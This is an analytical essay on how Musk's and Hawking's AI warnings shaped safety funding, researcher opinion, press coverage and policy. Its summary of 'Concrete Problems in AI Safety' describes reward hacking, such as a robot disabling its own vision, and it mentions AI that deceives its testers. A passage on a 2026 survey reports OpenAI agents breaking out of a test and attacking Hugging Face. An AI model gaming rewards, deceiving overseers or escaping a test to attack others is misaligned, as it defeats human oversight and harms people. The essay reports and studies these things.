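MIRI's growth was a large part of the increase in 2015, and MIRI had its own long-standing donors. Its 2014 revenue was about $290,000 more than Farquhar's figure for all technical research at non-profits that year, so it probably had some money to expand before Musk gave anything. Some donors may have given more in late 2014 because they had read about Musk and Hawking, but yearly totals cannot show this.

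In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, promised £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. This was more than Musk had committed, although the centre covered more than existential risk. It expected to fill its first research posts in April 2017, so it did not contribute to the growth that Farquhar measured up to 2016.

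The Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" in general, not for proposals about AI. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), CSER's executive director, explained that the plan came from CSER. He said that the new centre built on the agenda from Puerto Rico and that Musk's grants had "helped massively boost this field". But Musk was an adviser to CSER and had just helped fund its joint centre with Oxford, so some public gratitude was to be expected, and this praise tells us little about why the trustees chose the proposal.

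Hawking's name was useful in announcing the award, and the University of Cambridge (2015) quoted him in its news release on the "huge value in getting it right". He may also have impressed the trustees, since he was a Cambridge scientist who had spoken publicly on the subject. But the release came out after they had decided, and it says the centre was a response to the Trust's call for bold ideas.

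### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects had succeeded, because the benefits lay far in the future. FLI required annual progress reports, but a list of papers would not show which ones the researchers would have written anyway.

A few grantees are easier to follow. Russell went on to lead the Berkeley centre, and Christiano joined OpenAI. The AI Impacts project, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, also received a grant and was still active when it republished Farquhar's review. But Russell was already warning about AI, and AI Impacts existed to study the subject, so the grants funded work they already wanted to do.

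A better test would be whether the grants drew in people who had been working on other things. Dietterich said his grant would "launch work" on a kind of problem that AI research had not yet tackled. Francesca Rossi, another winner, thought the programme filled a gap in research funding around the world. Both had just received money from FLI and had attended its conference beforehand, so they were not a random sample of their profession.

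Farquhar found in 2017 that most of the money for academic technical research still came through FLI. He hoped that people trained on FLI projects would move to larger centres as the grants ran out, but could not yet say whether they had. He noted that several key researchers had already left universities and non-profits for DeepMind and OpenAI. A grantee who made the same move would have stayed in the field but left the kind of institution the grants were meant to build up.

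The roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants would make a useful comparison group, but nobody seems to have made the comparison. If researchers who narrowly missed a grant were as likely as recipients to be working on AI safety five years later, the money probably changed few careers.

The programme also missed some of the people it most needed. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. GiveWell thought that this pressure on budgets and the long application may have led some leading institutions to withdraw strong proposals. This may also partly explain why deep learning received less attention than it deserved. That was probably the programme's most serious gap, since deep learning went on to dominate the field.

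### The donor and the speaker

Musk's money and his speeches had different effects. FLI could have made the same 37 grants with $6 million from an unknown donor. The only public statement of his that clearly helped raise the money was the tweet that prompted Tegmark to contact him. Musk gave the demon speech after the two had discussed a gift, so FLI did not need the speech to get the money.

Musk's fame made the grants more attractive to publicise. The University of Oxford announced its share under the headline *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), though Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme. Oxford presumably thought his name would impress people. Musk's involvement may have led some academics to apply and others to stay away, but nobody seems to have asked them.

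If Musk had spoken about AI safety but given no money, Open Philanthropy would still have been investigating it. But FLI would have needed another donor to make a large call for proposals in 2015. At the rate of his early support for FLI, Tallinn would have taken 60 years to match the first round of grants.

Relying on one rich man was also risky. By May 2016 Musk had turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on a similar scale. FLI still had $4 million of Musk's gift to award, but Farquhar warned that the field might face a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the first round of grants ended.

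## Whether researchers moved towards the subject or away from it

Grants could expand AI safety only if machine learning researchers were willing to do the work. If Musk and Hawking had driven researchers away, prominent ones would probably not have signed FLI's letters, and conference organisers would probably have kept the subject off their programmes. Many of the best-known researchers did not keep their distance, though some others surely did.

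### Signatures and conference sessions

About 8,600 people had signed the January 2015 open letter by the summer of 2016, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which is discussed below. Anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence about the profession. The individual names are better evidence, because they include critics of Musk such as LeCun and Etzioni.

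FLI's July 2015 letter is a better test, because by then researchers had seen six months of headlines about Musk and the Terminator. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Conn counted more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers among its signatories. Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni signed it, as did six past presidents of AAAI, along with Musk, Hawking and Wozniak. Plenty of people worried about autonomous weapons while dismissing superintelligence, but researchers who were too embarrassed to be associated with the celebrities could have declined to sign.

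Conference time is scarce, so devoting it to a subject suggests more interest than signing a letter, which takes a minute. At AAAI's meeting in January 2015, Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI, and Tegmark spoke at a new workshop on AI, ethics and society. In July an FLI representative ran a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and talked to hundreds of researchers. In December FLI helped to organise a symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the other leading conference in the field. The symposium included a panel on long-term research priorities.

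These details come from FLI's review of its own year, and FLI had arranged much of the activity itself. Its booth shows only that it sought out researchers. But the NIPS organisers included the symposium in their programme, and 500 people chose to hear Russell speak. The following June, academics from several universities ran a workshop at ICML on making machine learning reliable outside the laboratory.

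Part of the explanation may be that the two sides wanted much the same thing. In May 2015 Scott Alexander collected statements by eminent AI researchers who had taken a strong public position on the danger. As Krakovna (2015) related in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, both his sceptics and his believers thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, though they differed in emphasis. Alexander sympathised with the believers and left out everyone who had said nothing, so his list doesn't show average opinion. But the overlap helps to explain how LeCun could tell Musk he was wrong in November and sign FLI's letter in January.

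### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to give AI safety a place in ordinary machine learning. Six researchers wrote it, three at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

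- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn to throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, without asking people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should try out different ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
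- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

For each problem the paper proposes approaches and experiments. In the vase example, a designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else it might break. She could penalise any change from the way the room looked at the start, but the robot would also try to stop people from changing things. She could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box could do harm. A doctoral student could work on this in a simulation without having any opinion about superintelligence.

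In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided relying on the "extreme scenarios" involving superintelligent agents that, they wrote, much of the public discussion of accidents had highlighted. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They placed FHI and MIRI in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

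"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably have taken a practical approach even if no celebrity had read Bostrom or warned of demons and Terminators. For the extreme scenarios, it cited Bostrom's book, not anything by Musk or Hawking. Bostrom had argued at length and with many qualifications, and the paper still rejected his framing as the wrong one for other researchers. Celebrities had, however, helped create the "great deal of public discussion" from which the paper distanced itself.

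The paper's tone was nothing like Musk's, but his gift to FLI and the Puerto Rico conference he attended both contributed to it. Paul Christiano, one of the six who wrote it, had an FLI grant, so Musk's gift probably paid for part of his time. Shane Legg, Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, who had all attended the conference or helped to organise it, commented on drafts.

Its wording was mild, but not everyone involved thought the danger was mild. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2016 he and his co-authors chose the framing they thought most productive, and other researchers took it up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes their list of five problems as commonly cited, and compares three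 of them with real system failures to find what the original definitions miss.

### Safety teams at companies

By 2017 people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain were publishing research on safety. That year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together described a way to train a system on human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the one they preferred, and the system learned to do more of what they liked. OpenAI went on to train ChatGPT with a later version of this method.

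The teams were tiny by Farquhar's estimates, while thousands of people were attending NIPS. Founders such as Legg and Christiano had already been interested in AI safety, so they had not been won over from hostility. A handful of researchers entered the field, and most of the others neither joined nor opposed them. By about 2016, someone who worked on AI safety could expect people at a conference to listen politely but not pursue the subject.

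### Opinion before and just after the warnings

The best measure of expert opinion from before the warnings is a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, from people at conferences on human-level AI to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Of 549 people, 170 replied, including 29 of the 100 most-cited scientists. In one question, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist some day, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

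The figures Muehlhauser quoted in December 2014 match the answers of the most-cited scientists. These scientists answered before Hawking or Musk had said anything notable about AI, so at least some leading researchers already thought the danger was real. Only 29 people answered, though, and those who found the subject silly may have ignored the email. Nobody seems to have asked the same groups the same question after 2015, which would have been the most direct way to see whether the warnings changed their views.

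In March 2016 Etzioni sent a question to 193 senior AI researchers who had been honoured as AAAI fellows, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. He published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

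Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and reported the answer as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. They were right, because someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted among the 92.5% who supposedly saw no threat. The poll does show that few senior researchers thought the matter urgent. But Etzioni did not ask why, and someone could answer "more than 25 years" whatever they thought of Musk.

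### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each of the four rounds. AI Impacts asks respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now, and offers five answers from "much less" to "much more". It also asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

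| Survey date | Where respondents had published | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 69% |
| October 2023 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | About 70% |
| December 2024 | 6 conferences and journals | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

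The 2016 survey round took place less than two years after Musk's remark about the demon, when any irritation should still have been fresh. Researchers who had come to resent the subject could have said they wanted less safety research, but only about 12% of respondents did, while about half wanted more.

The same survey gave some respondents a short argument by Russell. He wrote that a system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about will often push the missing thing to an extreme, much as a genie grants a wish too literally. About 70% thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The majority view, that the problem mattered but was not urgent, was close to what Andrew Ng was saying about Mars, though he also ridiculed the concern.

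Support for safety research then rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence came only two years closer, as Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Over the next two rounds, the date came 17 years closer, but support rose by just three points. So most of the growth in support came before ChatGPT, and before researchers as a group decided that human-level machines might be near. The everyday failures of systems that companies were by then using widely may have changed their minds.

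Some of the change may be an artefact, because AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in the 2022 survey and from six in 2023, so the later respondents were a somewhat different group. The survey also defines "safety research" broadly, to include any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as making systems easier to understand, and someone could want more of that without ever thinking about extinction. On the other hand, respondents were judging the level of effort at the time, which rose a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so those who wanted "more" in 2022 were asking for more than those who gave the same answer six years earlier.

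### The survey of December 2024

When AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, the answers were already more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, describes how the survey was done. The team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in those venues.

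Respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. They disagreed about which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

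Many of them worried more about other risks. 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents in 2023 had also been hopeful on the whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of them thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

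Critics have said that the surveys overstate the danger, and Scientific American ran that complaint under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People already interested in AI risk started AI Impacts, and asking someone for the probability of extinction encourages an answer above zero. The low response rate matters more for judging whether the celebrities alienated researchers. Researchers who are sick of the subject are the most likely to delete an invitation to discuss it, so a survey could easily miss the people the celebrities put off. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem by offering participants a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, but 85% of those it reached still did not answer.

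Researchers at University College London asked people "What worries you most about AI?" without prompting them about extinction. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the 3,718 respondents named existential risk. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, and most worried about how people would use AI once it had left the laboratory. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that the survey's response rate was only 4%. The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still think first of deepfakes when asked what worries her most.

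Other recent surveys show concern among smaller or more specialised groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study, held in late 2025, of 272 international experts who judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and losses on that scale would be far less severe than extinction.

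In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described what seems to be the same survey and reported that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The sample is small. The survey also came a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, so researchers had a much more recent event than Musk's involvement to think about.

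None of these surveys can isolate the celebrities' effect. AI Impacts has no survey data from before 2014, and nobody asked respondents where they had first heard about the danger or whether the source had put them off. There is also no comparison group, since every AI researcher who read a newspaper in 2015 saw much the same headlines.

### What interviewers heard

Interviews can reveal people's reasons better than surveys can. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk to them. About three-quarters said at some point that they expected very general AI to arrive eventually. They split fairly evenly on whether the alignment problem was a valid worry.

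People who rejected the argument most often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work. Others said that humans have conflicting goals too, or that companies would test systems before releasing them. Some were more worried about people misusing AI. The most common objections were about the argument itself rather than Musk or science fiction, though the published tallies do not show how often either came up.

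This is only modest evidence against the idea that the messengers were the main obstacle. The interviews took place more than seven years after the demon speech, and many participants would have been students or teenagers when the speech took place. People also tend to give strangers their respectable reasons. It is harder to say "I thought my colleagues would laugh at me" than "I expect testing will catch it", and a researcher may not know which reason kept her away from the subject.

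More recent interviews have a different weakness. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, released videos of 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked for helpful discussions in 2016, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and members of safety teams were over-represented, so the videos do not help explain why other people stayed away.

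### What else could have changed researchers' minds

*Superintelligence*, published at about the same time as the warnings, gave researchers a full argument to accept or attack. Amodei and colleagues cited it, though partly to explain what they were not doing. Its effect is hard to separate from the celebrities' because Musk and Gates recommended it, and some researchers presumably read it to find out why it was getting so much attention.

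Russell had the standing that the celebrities lacked. AI Impacts chose his words to put the argument to researchers, which suggests that its staff expected them to get a fair hearing. But his authority was limited in deep learning, where the most important work was happening, because many in the field thought of him as belonging to an older school of AI. The Puerto Rico conference may have mattered so much because it brought Russell together with younger deep learning researchers such as Sutskever.

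Researchers themselves most often cited progress in AI as the explanation. *Concrete Problems* opens with recent advances in computer vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and Go. It then argues that accidents matter more as systems learn by trial and error, work in more complicated surroundings and act with less supervision. Neither the advances nor the argument depended on Hawking's interviews.

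AlphaGo, which DeepMind revealed in January 2016, is the most famous example. It came too late to explain the January 2015 letter or that year's conference sessions, but just before *Concrete Problems*, Etzioni's poll and the first AI Impacts survey. Those three therefore reflect the effect of AlphaGo as well as any effect the celebrities had. The conference remains the best single explanation for 2015, but progress in AI probably did more than any messenger in the years after that.

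Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most important researchers to change their minds, fit this pattern. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He had also come to suspect that digital systems might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of a model can share whatever each has learned. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him in 2026 as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

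Bengio gave a similar reason. In a TED talk quoted in the same article, he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years. He had read Russell's 2019 book on the subject and heard the arguments from his students, but he did not think the matter pressing until he used ChatGPT. In 2023 he added that researchers like to feel good about their work and so tend to look away from evidence that it could be dangerous. They would have been tempted to do so whoever gave the warning. Musk's talk of demons may have made it easier to look away, but Bengio did not say so.

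### Did irritation slow researchers down?

Celebrity messengers probably slowed some researchers' move towards the subject a little. Senior critics were plainly annoyed, which probably made them less likely to read a long book by a philosopher. But they still signed the letters and attended the conferences, and their usual reason for not working on the problem was that it was too remote. In the 2016 survey, many more researchers doubted that the work was timely than doubted that the problem was real. More tact from Musk would not have changed that view, since Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in response to news from their own field.

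Irritation may have affected the kind of safety research people did more than the number of people who did it. Work on cleaning robots and boat races spread easily because it had nothing to do with the Terminator. If embarrassment also kept people from studying problems peculiar to very capable systems, such as how to tell whether a machine cleverer than its testers is deceiving them, it could have done more harm than we could detect by counting researchers. But Amodei and colleagues had good scientific reasons to prefer problems they could run experiments on, and those reasons may fully explain the kind of research people chose.

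The largest gap in the evidence is about people who were choosing a research topic in 2015 and 2016. Nobody seems to have asked doctoral students of those years whether they considered AI safety, what their supervisors said about it, or whether Musk came up. Most are now in mid-career and could still be asked, though ten years of news about Musk would influence their answers. A list of the researchers who turned down FLI's invitations to Puerto Rico, with the reasons they gave at the time, would be better evidence. Tegmark made many of the invitation calls himself, but he has written mostly about those who accepted.

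## What the press and political attention achieved

Few of the people who heard Musk's and Hawking's warnings built AI systems. The rest could help the cause mainly as voters, or as officials who controlled spending and wrote rules. In December 2014 Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that comments by Musk and Hawking, together with Bostrom's book, had "the media buzzing". Examples of governments acting because of this attention are much harder to find.

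### What one newspaper printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best long-run measure of coverage. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. He and Ethan Fast searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked which hopes and concerns on a list it expressed, including the concern that humans would lose control of powerful AI.

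The share of articles mentioning AI began rising steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's op-ed. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but noted that the rise followed a revival of deep learning and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI scientists that Horvitz had helped lead. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. So coverage was already growing fast when the celebrities spoke up, and they did not make it pessimistic overall.

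Celebrity messengers may have changed what pessimistic coverage of AI was about. Fear of losing control became more than three times as common in AI articles as it had been in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI coverage between 2010 and 2015, and a 2015 article quoted by Fast and Horvitz names Musk and Hawking as people who worry. But they also quote a 2009 article in which computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, so reporters were covering the concern before any celebrity brought it to them.

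The workers also found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles about one speech could noticeably change a year's figure. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted did not express the concern.

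Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on Reddit from 2010 to 2015, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper. It would help to know how many of the articles about losing control mentioned Musk, Hawking or Gates, and whether such articles kept appearing in months when none of the three had said anything, but Fast and Horvitz did not count this.

### What the public thought

We can't tell whether Hawking's warning about AI made people more afraid of it. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) appeared about two weeks after his BBC interview and opened with the warning. It reported that four in ten people under 30 thought AI would probably lead to the end of the human race, but we don't have an answer to the same question from a year earlier to compare.

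Monmouth University polled 1,005 Americans by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, after the January letter, Musk's gift and Gates's and Wozniak's remarks had all been in the news. Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, while 55% were not.

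How much people had heard about AI made almost no difference to whether they were worried. Among those who had heard a lot, 44% were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the warnings had alarmed the public, the people who followed the news about AI should have been the most worried.

This is the best evidence that the headlines did little to change public opinion, but it has weaknesses. College graduates were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI and much less likely to worry (28%, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less). Well-informed people might therefore have been calmer than average without the news, which could have raised their worry to the average. The pollsters also asked what people had heard about AI, not about Musk, and only about 120 respondents had heard a lot.

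Many Americans were suspicious of AI long before Musk was famous. The poll repeated a question the firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987 about what effect AI would have on society. In 1987, 39% of Americans expected more harm than good, and in 2015, 42% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, and most of that drop was matched by a rise in the share expecting equal amounts of both.

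When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question about human existence, 55% were worried, 11 points more than in 2015. Opinions about jobs and quality of life had hardly changed. The poll came out in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and before Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, so neither he nor the other scientists who spoke up that spring can explain the increase. Musk might have had some slow effect over eight years, but ChatGPT is a more obvious explanation, since millions of people had just tried it.

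The polls of 2014 and 2015 disagree about who was worried. YouGov reported in its headline that the young were, but in Monmouth's poll people aged 18 to 34 were slightly less worried than those over 55. The pollsters asked different questions, and probably few respondents had thought about the subject enough to have a settled opinion.

### A hearing at the United Nations

Politicians could act on the warnings even if most voters ignored them. On 7 October 2015, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at the United Nations headquarters in New York. In *AI safety at the United Nations*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that he had never been there before and called it "quite the adventure".

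Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), and AI was not the main subject. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) describes a side event on how countries should prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the part led by Bostrom and Tegmark was meant to make delegates more aware of what AI and autonomous robots could do then and were likely to do later. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) also mentions the risks AI posed to national and international security.

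The organisers invited two academics who had written at length on the subject, and none of the celebrity messengers. A year of headlines about Hawking and Musk probably made AI seem a more natural topic for the programme, though nobody has said so. Bostrom already had a best-selling book, which would have been reason enough to invite him.

The most concrete political result of the period may be the Centre on AI and Robotics at UNICRI. In a November 2016 presentation on the Centre, UNICRI (2016) listed the talks by Bostrom and Tegmark in its account of earlier work. The Centre was to collect knowledge, raise awareness and keep policymakers informed. It had no power to restrict research, but it gave the subject a place inside the UN system about a year after the talks.

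### The reports of October 2016

In Britain, existential risk researchers gained an audience by talking about other subjects. In September 2015, the think tank Policy Exchange held a meeting with CSER in London as part of a research programme on welfare and the workplace. The Future of Life Institute's account, *Policy Exchange* (2015), opens with a warning from Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, that automation could make a third of existing British jobs obsolete.

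The following March, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a group that advised governments on large risks, submitted joint written evidence. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists this submission. The report the committee published on 12 October, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), cited evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI.

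But the MPs mostly wanted AI systems to be transparent, unbiased and accountable (Oxford Martin School, 2016). They also recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology (HSF Kramer, 2016). Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted Tania Mathias, the acting chair, as saying it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". She did think scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions should begin at once, because science fiction was "slowly becoming science fact".

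UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* records a letter from the Alan Turing Institute about the proposed Commission, a government response in January 2017, and the end of the inquiry that May. No law on advanced AI followed. The celebrities may have helped interest MPs in AI, but so may AlphaGo's victory a week before the inquiry opened. Mathias used the game as an example of what AI could already do.

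The White House published its own report on the future of AI on the same day as the committee. Officials had held four workshops between May and July in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Washington and New York. The report discussed superintelligence, which some of the best-known people in science and technology had been warning about for two years, but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

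### Musk's hour with Obama

Musk told jurors in April 2026 that he had warned Barack Obama about AI in person. According to Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026), he said the meeting took place in 2015. Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI* adds that they met alone, and that Musk said he "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI instead of asking for favours for his companies. He said Obama had not taken the warning seriously because AI was not yet very smart.

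His interest in the lawsuit is a reason for caution about this testimony, as with the rest, but he had told versions of the story before he sued, which makes it easier to accept. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, reported him saying that he had used a meeting with Obama to urge regulation. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had spoken to Obama directly and had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) quoted him as saying that this "was futile" and that "nobody listened".

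Obama wrote in September 2026 that he had followed AI for more than a decade and did not think its likely impact was overhyped (Hindustan Times, *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails*, 2026). This is consistent with Musk's account, but Obama could have become interested in AI around 2015 for many other reasons.

Musk also lobbied publicly for regulation. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to be "proactive", because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. He wanted regulators to be able to tell every company to pause, since a company that paused alone would fall behind. Fortune (2017) noted how strange the call for regulation sounded from someone sometimes associated with opposing it.

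Musk's hour alone with the president was more than any AI safety organisation could have arranged for itself, but by his own account it achieved nothing. Joint evidence from four little-known organisations at least reached a parliamentary report. The difference may have been in what they asked for. A committee can easily cite a researcher in a paragraph. Musk wanted a government to restrain a growing industry because of machines that did not exist, and probably no one could have persuaded a president to do that in 2015.

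### Present harms

Some critics thought the warnings had received too much attention. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence was a distraction from the real problem, the discrimination that developers were building into the algorithms behind many systems already in use. She named Musk and Bostrom, and complained that their warnings had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Crawford had no wish to flatter Musk, so her complaint is useful evidence that the warnings had brought in money and attention.

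Crawford also offered an explanation for the imbalance. In a passage that Boing Boing reposted, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might well be a new "apex predator", but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in the journal *Nature* that October, argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems that companies and governments had already deployed.

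Leonardo Impett made a related criticism when he reviewed Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in New Left Review. He described the people around AI safety as science popularisers, usually physicists, with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists". He acknowledged that AI researchers were also involved, but said it would be a mistake to think the movement had "emerged organically" among worried engineers in machine learning laboratories.

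The field's early history supports Impett's view, and later scholarship gives a similar picture. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. This doesn't make the danger less real, but it gives politicians a reason to ask whether the people they are hearing from represent anyone else. In 2015, engineers worried about biased software had no celebrity like Musk to get them into the newspapers.

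Crawford's charge that the celebrities were a distraction is weaker when applied to governments, because what policymakers wrote in 2016 shows no sign of it. The Commons committee asked for transparency and fairness, which were her own concerns. The White House set superintelligence aside, and Crawford helped run its New York workshop.

It is harder to judge whether the warnings diverted money from other problems. Musk's $10 million would have paid for a great deal of research on discrimination, but there is no sign that he would have spent it on that, and some of the grants he funded dealt with jobs and weapons. The critics have a better case that the warnings took time and prestige from other problems, since conference sessions and newspaper space are limited, but nobody has measured what was displaced.

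### Testing the distraction hypothesis

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the charge. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five, with a line or two of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

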